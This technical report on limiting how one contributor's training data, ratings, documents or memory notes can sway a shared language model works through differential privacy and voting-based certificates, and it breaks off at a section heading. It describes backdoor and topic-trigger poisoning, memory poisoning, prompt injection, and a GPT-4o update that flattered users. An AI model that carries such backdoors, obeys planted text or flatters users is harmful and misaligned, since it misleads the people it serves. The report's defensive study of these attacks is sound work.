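# Bounding how one party's fine-tuning data affects other users of a shared model

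## How one user's data reaches the other users of a shared model

A language model is a program that generates text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text it reads when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the surrounding software adds. Most people who use a language model share it with others. A company builds or licenses one model, puts it behind an app, and serves thousands of customers from the same copy, often with a common document store and set of saved notes. In this report, "shared model" means that whole arrangement.

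Sharing a model matters mainly because customers put data in as well as taking answers out. Companies train on their customers' conversations and ratings, and the software looks things up in documents and notes that customers wrote. A contributor is any person, account or organisation whose data enters the training, the document store or the memory. In principle, any contributor can change the answers everyone else gets. It is harder to determine how large that change can be and whether anyone can prove a limit on it.

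### Routes that change the weights

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a huge body of general text and training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Each example, or record, is typically a prompt paired with the answer the model ought to give, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, use the term for any update to the weights that adapts a model to a task, whether it changes all of them or only a small add-on. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) note in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning sets often hold only thousands of examples, so one busy contributor can supply a noticeable share.

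Customers' own records are one source of training data for a shared model. *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), a help page from the customer-service software company Intercom, describes how the company trains its own models on conversation logs from Fin, its AI support agent. Intercom then deploys those models in the product its customers use. A training record typically holds the exchange between Fin and the person asking, some attributes such as the date and the length of the answer, and any help articles that Fin looked up. Before training, Intercom removes whatever identifies the person or the customer company. It excludes data from customers who opt out, customers with European or Australian hosting, and trial accounts, among others.

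De-identification protects the people in the conversations, but it doesn't limit one customer's influence on the model, which can learn a false statement about refunds just as well with every name removed. Removing names may even make that influence harder to limit, because a company that deletes the customer's name from each record, and keeps no separate index of who supplied it, can no longer count how many records came from one customer. Leaving out trial accounts probably helps, since a saboteur then has to become a paying customer first, though Doyle does not give that as the reason.

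How much of a record the contributor controls depends on how the company collects it. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish direct submission, where the contributor writes both the prompt and the answer, from hosted interaction, where the contributor writes the prompt and the company's model writes the answer. Hosted interaction seems safer, but less so for a product like Fin, which answers from help articles that the customer wrote and so gives the customer a good deal of control over the answers.

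Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, for training unless the user opts out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced the change, which exempts business plans. The data GitHub lists include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as outputs that the user accepted or modified, so a user can rewrite the model's answer before it becomes training material.

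The other way a user's data reaches the weights is through ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company runs reinforcement learning after fine-tuning a model on example answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Users' votes can be one of those signals. Each record is then a prompt, a reply and a vote, and the user chooses only the prompt and the vote.

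In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and within days it began to withdraw it. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The episode suggests that some users' ordinary votes can help shift the answers all users get, even without an attacker, though it does not isolate the effect of those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a single user deliberately planted false claims in a model using only prompts and votes.

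One user's data can affect other users within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, turns users' reactions to its coding model into reward signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The company tests each version before release, but people cannot read through billions of tokens of user interactions in that time.

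### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means supplying data to change how the model behaves for others. The crudest form changes the model's answers to all kinds of questions, which users or testers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice. Li and colleagues define it as a learned behavior in which the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. For example, a support assistant might answer every question correctly except those that mention one model of printer, for which it gives a fraudster's telephone number.

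Early triggers were single odd words, but newer ones, according to Li and colleagues, include long templates, whole topics and cues in another language. Topic triggers are troubling because innocent users will set them off just by asking about the topic. Ordinary testing offers little protection, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger and doesn't happen to use it will see the model behave normally.

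Fine-tuning data can also cause harm when nobody has poisoned it. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that entirely benign fine-tuning samples could weaken a model's safety training. Limiting one contributor's influence therefore has some value even for an operator who trusts every customer, because the limit also applies to accidental harm.

### Routes that change only what the model reads

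Retrieval means fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the context. Fin's product page describes a typical sequence, in which one model searches the available sources for passages that match the question in meaning and keeps a handful of candidates. A second model scores the candidates for relevance and usefulness and picks the final ones, and a third writes the answer from those. None of these steps changes the weights. To mislead someone through retrieval, a poisoned passage must be retrieved as a candidate and then influence the answer.

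Whom a bad article misleads depends on who shares the store that holds it. Intercom keeps each customer's articles in that customer's own workspace, so a bad article there should affect only the people that customer serves. Others are at risk when many parties can write to one store. Retrieved text can also reach other users through training, because the training records that Doyle describes include the articles Fin retrieved. A passage that was at first only retrieved can therefore end up in the weights of a model that every customer uses.

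Shared memory consists of stored notes from past interactions that the system may reuse for other users. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a current example in Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside a team's Slack channels. It keeps notes for each channel and a separate set for the whole workspace. A conversation in one public channel can lead it to save a workspace note, which it then consults in every other channel, including private ones. It saves some notes at a user's request and others on its own initiative. Anyone in a channel can correct or delete that channel's notes by talking to it. Notes are not shared between workspaces.

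A document store usually saves a document whole, whereas a memory system tends to extract what seems important from a conversation and rewrite it before saving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *MemPoison*. They also stress that in a shared workspace assistant, messages from any member or hijacked account can still influence later answers to other people.

The most direct route is text posted in a shared conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains that anyone in a channel can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, and that the assistant also reads the channel's history and can search public channels it has not joined. The product is designed for this kind of teamwork, but it also means that a stray message from a colleague or an intruder becomes part of what the model reads when it answers someone else.

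Effects that come through the weights are harder to undo than those that come through the context. A change in the weights is present in every conversation with the model, and the operator can remove it only by going back to an earlier version or retraining. Text in the context acts only while it is there, and deleting the passage or note usually ends its effect, although Anthropic warns that editing or deleting a message does not alter what Claude has already received. Researchers also tend to study the two separately. Li and colleagues, for instance, exclude attacks that work purely through prompts or retrieved content from their survey because no weights change.

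### Changed answers and exposed data

One party can harm the other users of a shared model by changing the answers they get or by exposing their data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies the first harm as an integrity violation and the second as a privacy compromise. It lists backdoor poisoning under both categories, along with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later read.

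The double listing makes sense because an attacker can poison a model in order to expose other contributors' data. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on about 5,000 honest records plus a few poisoned ones, which taught the models to produce questions on a given topic when asked. The models then produced other contributors' questions as well as the attacker's. With 50 poisoned records, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model on a set of mathematics problems.

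From here on, this report covers changed answers. Exposure still comes up repeatedly because differential privacy, the best-developed tool for limiting influence, began as a protection against exposure.

### An assistant with 1,000 customers

Suppose a company runs an assistant for 1,000 customers and fine-tunes it on 100 records from each, or 100,000 in all. The assistant also draws on a shared document store, to which every customer can add passages, and on a shared memory that collects notes from everyone's conversations. One hostile customer wants the other 999 to get a wrong answer to some question.

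That customer controls 100 records out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Researchers write k for the number of poisoned units that a guarantee allows for, and the unit always has to be stated. In this example, k is 100 if the units are records and 1 if they are customers. The other 999 customers need a guarantee that holds for one poisoned customer, because one that holds only for a single poisoned record may protect them very little.

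A share of 0.1% does not measure how much a customer can influence answers through the store or the memory. If only three passages in the store concern the question and the hostile customer wrote two of them, the thousands of other passages hardly matter. Hillel and colleagues list dilution to such small shares among the reasons why people have regarded training on user feedback as low-risk.

The example is simpler than real deployments, where customers supply very unequal amounts of data and a determined customer may open several accounts. It also combines features that are found in separate products. Fin pools training data but keeps its customers' documents separate. Claude Tag has a shared memory, which it limits to one workspace.

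### A bound and a filter

A filter defends against poisoning by scoring each record for signs of trouble, such as odd wording or distance from the rest of the data, and removing the suspicious ones. Filters take little compute, leave most honest data alone, and can catch careless attacks, but they depend on poisoned data looking different from honest data. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, the poisoned records read like ordinary requests for practice questions, and the best filter missed most of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned records caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.378 out of a possible 1.

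Testing the finished model has a similar weakness, because tests find the problems their designers thought to look for. OpenAI's evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on its release measured flattery.

A bound is a limit that holds whatever the poisoner does. For example, if 1,000 customers each rate a product from 1 to 5 and the shop publishes the average, one dishonest customer can move that average by at most 4/1,000, or 0.004 of a star. The shop doesn't need to know what a dishonest rating looks like, but it does need to know how many ratings one person controls, because someone with 50 of the 1,000 accounts can move the average by up to 0.2. Every bound of this kind depends on a condition, nearly always that at most k units of data are poisoned.

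Ordinary fine-tuning places no useful bound on how far one customer's 100 records can push the model's answer to a particular question. A bound has to be built in, and a method that does not try to tell honest data from poison must restrain both. A customer who is the only one to supply a correct but unusual fact is therefore treated the same way as a saboteur. A bound can also be true but useless, for example if it tolerates three poisoned records and the attacker has 100. Filters can still help, and an operator can run one in front of a method that has a bound, but only the bound gives the other 999 customers an assurance that does not depend on the attacker's lack of skill.

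Three main methods bound, or nearly bound, how much one party's data can affect a shared model's other users. Differentially private training caps each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise, so that the model would come out much the same with or without that record. A second method trains many models on separate portions of the data and combines their outputs by vote, so that a hostile customer whose records all fall in one portion corrupts only one model. A third records where every item came from and keeps customers' data apart, so that less of it mixes. The disputes concern how many records one party controls, compared with the number the guarantees allow for; whether private training stops poisoning in practice; and whether any guarantee about training covers poisoned text that arrives through prompts, retrieval or shared memory.

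## Differential privacy as a limit on each record's influence

One rating can change the shop's average only so much because every rating lies between 1 and 5, but training a neural network has no such built-in limit on one record's influence. Differential privacy adds random noise to the computation so that any output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed it in 2006 to protect people whose data goes into an analysis, since someone who sees the output learns little about any one of them. The same property limits how much one person can affect the output, so differential privacy can also serve as a defence against poisoning.

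### The definition

Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, so that two runs on the same data give two different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

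where Pr means probability. S can be any set at all, for example every model that gives the wrong deadline when someone asks about refunds. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Ignoring δ, one record can make a set of models at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and about 3,000 times at ε = 8. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the ratio fails to hold. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy.

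Papers define "differ in one record" in different ways. Abadi and colleagues count adding or removing one record as a single change, while *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) counts replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so it counts as two changes under the first convention, and an operator who quotes an ε should state which convention applies. An operator can also choose a larger privacy unit, such as everything one customer supplied, which gives a stronger guarantee but usually needs more noise.

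### One step of private training

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. The gradient gives the direction in which the model's error on those records rises fastest, and the program moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), introduced by Abadi and colleagues, limits each record's influence during training. They advise against the more obvious approach of training as usual and adding noise to the finished weights, because without a tight estimate of how the weights depend on the data, the operator would have to add enough noise for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

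Take the assistant with 1,000 customers and 100,000 records, and borrow the settings from an example that Abadi and colleagues work through. One step then goes as follows:

1. The program includes each record in the batch with probability 1%, independently of the others, so a batch holds about 1,000 records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
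3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C. It leaves shorter gradients alone.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, and σ is 4 in this example.
5. It divides the result by 1,000, the expected batch size, and updates the weights.

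Clipping serves the same purpose as the 1-to-5 range. However extreme a record is, it can shift the sum by at most C, while the noise in that direction is typically about 4C. A thousand records that all push in the same direction can shift the sum by up to 1,000C, which is 250 times the noise. The model therefore learns patterns shared by many records, while the noise mostly hides a single record's effect at any one step.

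Real records rarely agree this closely, and the noise can harm the model. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often lowers a model's performance significantly, is very sensitive to settings such as the clipping limit, and can amplify existing biases.

### Adding up ε over the whole run

A single step reveals little about any record, but the example has 10,000 steps, and each record takes part in about 100 of them. The simplest accounting rule, basic composition, adds up the ε of every step. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total to a budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share can make it more accurate but leaves less for the others.

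Simple addition gives a needlessly large total because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. The actual privacy loss at a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed output's probability with the record and its probability without it. Since the output is random, so is the loss, and over thousands of steps the high and low values partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant to take advantage of this. It bounds certain averages of the loss at each step (the logarithms of its exponential moments), adds those bounds over all the steps, and converts the total into one pair of ε and δ. With suitable noise, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps roughly doubles it.

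For the example above, with δ at 0.00001, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. Strong composition, the best general rule available before it, gives 9.34 for the same training run. The tighter proof matters a great deal for poisoning because the limit on a record's influence depends on e^ε, which falls from about 11,400 to about 3.5. Later researchers tightened the accounting further, and Jagielski and colleagues put the total improvement over the naive analysis at more than a thousandfold.

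### From privacy to a bound on poisoning

Differential privacy was proposed as a way to limit what a dishonest participant can do before it was used against poisoning. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, applied it to auctions, where it leaves bidders with little to gain by lying, even when several collude. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the argument to machine learning.

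Their attacker is a strong one, who knows the entire training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of the noise. Only the actual random draw is hidden. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records. To describe the attacker's aim, Ma and colleagues give every possible model a cost, which measures how far that model falls short of what the attacker wants. A cost of zero is complete success. Because training is random, the attacker can only try to lower the expected cost, written J(D) for clean data and J(D′) for poisoned data. For costs that are never negative and pure ε-differential privacy, their theorem is

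J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof starts with a single poisoned record. Choose any number a ≥ 0 and let S be the set of all models whose cost is above a. The definition of differential privacy applies to every set, so it applies to this one:

Pr[cost of M(D) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost of M(D′) > a]

Because the cost is never negative, its expected value equals the area under the curve of Pr[cost > a] for a ≥ 0. The inequality holds at every a, so it also holds for the two areas, which gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′). Dividing both sides by e^ε gives the theorem for k = 1.

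Changing k records one at a time produces a chain of datasets from the clean one to the fully poisoned one. Neighbours in the chain differ by one record, so the one-record result applies at each step and multiplies the lower limit by e^(−ε). After k steps the factor is e^(−kε). This works because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including partly poisoned ones that nobody trains on. The rule that k changes turn ε into kε is called group privacy.

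Suppose the cost is 1 when the assistant gives the right refund deadline and 0 when it doesn't, and clean training produces the right answer with probability 95%. At ε = 0.1, an attacker with three poisoned records cannot push that probability below 0.95 × e^(−0.3), or about 70%. For attackers who want to do as much damage as possible, Ma and colleagues score the damage as a negative cost. With k poisoned records, the expected damage can then grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

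The theorem implies that to cut the expected cost by a factor of τ (tau), an attacker must poison at least (ln τ)/ε records, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Cut in the attacker's expected cost | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24 records | 3 records | 1 record |
| 1,000 times | 70 records | 7 records | 1 record |
| 1,000,000 times | 139 records | 14 records | 2 records |

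These are minimums, so an attacker with fewer records cannot achieve the cut, and one with more may still fail. Even so, the minimums in the right-hand column offer very little protection, and the hostile customer in the running example has 100 records. To guarantee that 100 records cannot cut the expected cost tenfold, the operator would need an ε of about 0.023 per record.

### The probability of a harmful answer

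An operator usually cares less about the average value of an attacker's objective than about the probability of a bad outcome. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) gives a short proof that, for pure differential privacy, bounding the expected value of every non-negative quantity is equivalent to bounding the probability of every event.

Let p be the probability that training on clean data leads to some harmful event, such as the assistant giving a fraudster's telephone number in reply to a certain prompt. With k poisoned records, group privacy as Jagielski and colleagues state it limits that probability to

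e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The second term is the δ that accumulates along the same chain of datasets. The first poisoned record adds δ. Each further record multiplies the accumulated total by e^ε and adds another δ, so k records give δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

That sum grows quickly. At ε = 1 and k = 10 it is about 12,800δ. If δ is 0.00001, a reasonable privacy setting for 100,000 records, the second term alone is 0.128. The bound then allows a 12.8% chance of harm from ten poisoned records, even if a clean model would never cause that harm. At 13 records the term exceeds 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Protection from poisoning therefore requires a far smaller δ than privacy alone. A δ of one in ten billion reduces the ten-record figure to about one in a million, but for the same amount of noise, a smaller δ means a larger ε. Ma and colleagues found a related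 weakness: under pure differential privacy no attacker can reduce a positive expected cost to zero, but with a positive δ their bound no longer rules this out once k is large enough.

The first term multiplies p, so it depends heavily on how likely the harm is under clean training. Suppose clean training has a 20% chance of producing a model that gets some obscure refund rule wrong. At ε = 1, two poisoned records raise the limit to about 1.48, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Now suppose the harm is giving out a particular fraudster's telephone number, which has a probability of, say, one in ten billion under clean training. At ε = 1, ten records raise the first term to only about two in a million, and the attacker needs 24 records to push it past 1. If δ is small enough, the bound is therefore much more useful against a backdoor that produces a specific, very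 unusual output than against a nudge on a question the model might have gotten wrong anyway.

The probability is over the random noise in training and any randomness in how the model picks its words. It isn't the share of users affected. The company trains the model once and serves it to everyone, so a 1% bound may mean a 1% chance that every customer who asks the question gets the wrong number.

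The prompt also has to be chosen in advance, or at least without knowledge of the noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), which deals with models that many parties train jointly, applies the group-privacy bound this way to the model's expected confidence in an answer for one given input. An attacker who picks a trigger before training meets this condition, but someone who searches the finished model for any prompt that produces a bad answer does not. If that search covers a million prompts, the relevant event is that at least one of them produces a bad answer. The inequality still holds for that event, but its probability p may be close to 1 even for a clean model, in which case the bound rules out nothing.

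### Why the operator does not have to find the poison

The proof holds whatever the poisoned records look like, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, however cleverly a record in them is written. Clipping applies the same limit to every record. The disguise that got poisoned records past the best filter in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments would therefore not help an attacker against differential privacy.

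The operator doesn't need to keep the method secret, because the theorem already assumes an attacker who knows everything except the noise. Abadi and colleagues go further and allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of the other records, a possibility they consider hard to exclude when the data is crowdsourced. The one-record guarantee still limits the effect of adding one more record, but limiting the combined effect of all the adversary's records requires the bound for k records. The operator also doesn't need a new proof when someone invents a new kind of data attack. Ma and colleagues count this generality as a main advantage over earlier defences, along with the guarantee's extension to any differentially private learner.

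The guarantee also holds after anything the operator later does with the model, provided that the later work does not use the training data again. This is the post-processing rule. To prove it, let f be any such later computation, such as compressing the model or asking it a fixed question, and let S be a set of harmful results. The result is in S exactly when the model is in T, the set of models for which f gives a result in S. The definition already limits the probability that the model is in T, so the same limit applies to the probability that the result is in S. If f is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness, and therefore on average.

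DP-SGD relies on the post-processing rule. As *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains, once the program has made a gradient private, applying it to the weights uses no more of the privacy budget. Another round of fine-tuning on the same customers' records reads the data again, so the operator has to add its ε to the total. The rule also gives no protection against poisoned text that reaches the model by another path, such as a retrieved passage.

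### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close a real attacker could get to the theoretical limit. They tested two older methods for simple statistical models, not DP-SGD or neural networks. Objective perturbation adds random noise to the formula that training minimises, while output perturbation adds it to the result of normal training.

The attack first picks k records to alter, then adjusts them in many small steps, each of which lowers the expected cost. One version takes less computation because it treats the learner as if it added no noise. The other works against the noisy learner directly. The version that generally did best first solved a relaxed problem in which it could alter every record, then selected the k records that had changed most.

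On a toy set of 317 points at ε = 0.1, altering ten points had little effect. When the attacker tried to steer the learner towards a chosen model, the expected value of the attacker's objective (lower is better for the attacker) was 3.43 with ten altered points and 1.20 when all 317 could be altered. The attacks improved steadily as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100. On real records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, the attack pushed a private classifier towards labelling a small group of abnormal patients as normal, with both kinds of noise. In a set of 1,598 red wines at ε = 1, poisoning 100 records (6.3%) substantially shifted the prediction for a poor wine towards a high score.

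In all these comparisons the attacks fell short of what the theorem allows. With all 317 toy points poisoned, the theorem would allow the attacker to cut the cost by a factor of tens of trillions, effectively to zero, yet the cost was still 1.20. Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The theorem relies only on the privacy property and not on how the particular learner works, so the true limit may be tighter, or their attacks may have been too weak. The first reason must account for part of the gap when all 317 points are poisoned, because the noise keeps the learner from landing exactly on the attacker's chosen model, whatever the data. With k fixed at 100, the attacks came closer to the theorem's limit when ε was raised from 0.1 to 0.5.

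Most of these experiments used settings where the theorem gives a weak guarantee. With 100 records at ε = 0.1 it allows a 22,000-fold cut, and with 100 records at ε = 1 it allows practically anything. The experiments show that someone with enough records can poison private learners, as the theory predicts, but they are a poor test of the guarantee against an attacker with two or three records.

Jagielski and colleagues partly addressed the gap by using poisoning attacks to find lower bounds on ε. They trained many models with DP-SGD, some on clean data and some with k poisoned records, and measured how reliably a test could tell the two groups apart. Under pure ε-differential privacy, no test can be right more than a fraction e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)) of the time. If a test does better, the true ε must be larger than claimed, so each successful attack gives a lower bound on ε. On standard benchmark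 datasets, in some natural settings, these bounds were within about a factor of ten of the ε proven by theory. That rules out another thousandfold improvement in the accounting for those settings. A factor of ten still matters, because it is the difference between 3 records and 24 in the first row of the table. Telling two groups of models apart is also easier than making a model do something harmful, so the results don't show how much harm a poisoner could cause.

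Better accounting for many records at once can tighten the bound somewhat. The general group-privacy formula starts from a single pair of ε and δ for one record and assumes the worst case for each additional record. DP-SGD allows a more direct calculation, because k clipped records in a batch can shift the sum by at most kC, and that shift can be compared with the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the privacy profile, the whole curve of ε and δ pairs that a training run satisfies. On two small image-recognition benchmarks, it reports better certified accuracy for DP-SGD than earlier accounting gave, which means that more test images come with a proof that changing a given number of records could not alter their correct classification. The certificates still weaken as training makes more passes over the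 data.

### The older link with robust statistics

Statisticians have studied estimates that withstand bad data since the 1960s. The median is the standard example, because one extreme value can shift an average by any amount but usually moves the median only slightly. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) saw that such estimates are good starting points for private ones, since an estimate that barely reacts to one data point needs little noise to hide that point. But robustness results assume reasonably well-behaved data, while privacy must hold for any data, so adding a small amount of noise isn't enough. Their procedure therefore proposes a limit on how much one point can change the estimate, privately tests whether that limit is safe for the data at hand, and releases an answer only if the test passes.

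Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) made the connection much more exact in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. They showed how to convert any robust estimator into a purely private one. They also proved that when the task is to estimate only a few quantities, the best private estimator has essentially the same error as the best estimator that tolerates about 1/ε corrupted samples. This fits the poisoning theorem, in which the number of records an attacker needs is also proportional to 1/ε. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) independently developed a similar conversion. It describes a "potential equivalence" for sufficiently well-behaved problems, but also points to cases where the best robust estimator does not yield the best private one. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses such a conversion to build private algorithms and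 the reverse conversion to prove that some private estimates are hard to compute.

Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy or robustness is the stricter condition, largely because they define robustness differently. Asi and colleagues call differential privacy stricter because it must hold for every dataset and keep whole probability distributions close. Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, calls it weaker than infinitesimal robustness, which limits how much an estimate responds to a vanishingly small amount of contamination. Robust statistical methods are also often designed to tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data, perhaps 5%, whereas a private algorithm typically tolerates corruption of a fixed number of records, however large the dataset grows.

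The equivalence is of limited help for a language model, which may have billions of weights. The general conversion from robustness to privacy by Asi and colleagues requires the robust method to tolerate a share of corrupted data that grows with the number of quantities to estimate. The poisoning bound uses the step from privacy to robustness, which has no such condition. Group privacy gives the same factor of e^(kε) regardless of the number of weights, although keeping ε small without degrading the model may be much harder for a larger model.

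## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

Differential privacy makes a poisoner less likely to succeed but seldom rules out success. An operator can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by training several models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote among their answers. For some prompts, the operator can then prove that no change to any k records would have altered the answer. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

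### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked out the standard version for classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns a record's content into a number, assigns each record to one of several shards. The shards don't overlap.
2. The operator trains one model on each shard.
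3. Every model labels the input, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

A record added to the training set falls into one shard and affects only the model trained on that shard, so it can change at most one vote. The same is true of removing a record.

This requires the hash to depend only on the record itself. If the operator assigned records to shards in order of arrival, one extra record would shift all the later ones into different shards. Training must also produce the same model from the same shard every time, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard's records and fix the random seed. Editing a record can affect two votes, because its new content may send it to another shard. They therefore count an edit as one removal plus one addition, and this section counts changes the same way.

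The proof makes no attempt to work out what a poisoned model would do. It assumes the worst, which is that one change gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. The most damaging use of a vote is to move it from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then after k changes the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k. The winner stays ahead if that number is at least 1, so the operator can certify the answer against k changes whenever

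V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 50 models vote and three options get 38, 9 and 3 votes. The winner leads by 29, so it is guaranteed to stay ahead even if an attacker changes 14 votes. An attacker who changes 15 could give the runner-up 24 votes and leave the original winner with 23.

The theorem still applies if the operator counts these votes on data that somebody has already poisoned. It covers every dataset within k changes of the one the operator used, which includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most k changes. So with a lead of 29 votes, the clean data would have produced the same answer as long as the attacker made no more than 14 changes.

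Splitting the data lowers accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of it. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 shards. The vote was right 95.9% of the time, although the individual models averaged only 77%, and half the test images had a correct label certified against 448 changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 50 shards gave 70% accuracy and a median certificate of nine changes, while 250 shards gave 56% and five changes. Adding shards raises the highest possible certificate, which is about half the number of shards, but it also makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree.

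*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that, if its conjecture is true, this kind of vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when the voting models are trained with the most data-efficient learner.

### Stability and validity

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The 2k+1 rule applies directly only to the first token, because an attacker who changes that token also changes the text that every model reads before voting on the next. Treating the whole answer as a single label avoids this problem, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, the models would rarely write exactly the same thing, so no answer would have much of a lead.

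Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify the tokens in order. All the models vote on the first token, then vote on the next with the winning token added to their input. If k changes to the training data cannot alter the first token, every unpoisoned model has the same input for the second vote as it would have had without those changes, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The whole stretch of text is therefore certified against the smallest number of changes certified at any position in it.

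Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that up to k changes to the data cannot change any token. Stability suits a chemical recipe, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 may matter, but it is too strict for most conversation. Cleaning advice is no worse if it begins with "To" instead of "You", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous with either opening. They therefore define a second property, validity, which means that up to k changes cannot produce a particular harmful output.

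Validity can hold against more spoiled votes than stability does. If three tokens have 38, 9 and 3 votes, an attacker must spoil 15 votes to change the winner, but 18 to make the third token win. Moving 18 votes from the leader to the third token leaves the leader behind by 20 to 21, while moving 17 leaves it ahead by 21 to 20.

The gap is much wider when the leading options are close. Suppose two harmless wordings have 26 and 24 votes and a harmful one has none. The lead of 2 is too small to certify stability against even one change. But to put the harmful wording ahead, the attacker has to move 18 votes to it, 10 from the first wording and 8 from the second, leaving each with 16.

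Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, automates this count. It moves votes from the leader to the harmful token until the leader is tied with the second option, then from both until they are tied with the third, and so on until the harmful token wins. Their printed formula appears to add the harmful token's own votes to the total, which would give 21 instead of 18 in the first example. This may be a misprint, and it makes no difference when the harmful token starts with no votes.

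For longer harmful texts, the method is to give the models the opening and check whether k changes could make them continue it. An ensemble that votes token by token can produce an exact phrase only if each of its tokens wins in turn, so blocking one token rules out that phrase, but not a paraphrase. For example, if a certificate rules out a fraudster's telephone number, the fraudster can still use a different one.

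Voting on every token is slow, so Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write several tokens alone before voting on whole phrases. For validity, five-token phrases cut the computation about fivefold and gave similar guarantees. Longer phrases spread the votes across more options. Later phrases in an answer were often easier to certify, partly because the models tended to settle into stock refusals.

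The multi-turn version covers a group of prompts together. An attacker who wants to keep a user misled through a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" has to succeed at every turn with the same poisoned data. The method uses mixed-integer programming, which solves optimisation problems involving yes-or-no choices, to find which shards the attacker should corrupt to affect the most prompts.

### What the certificates covered in tests

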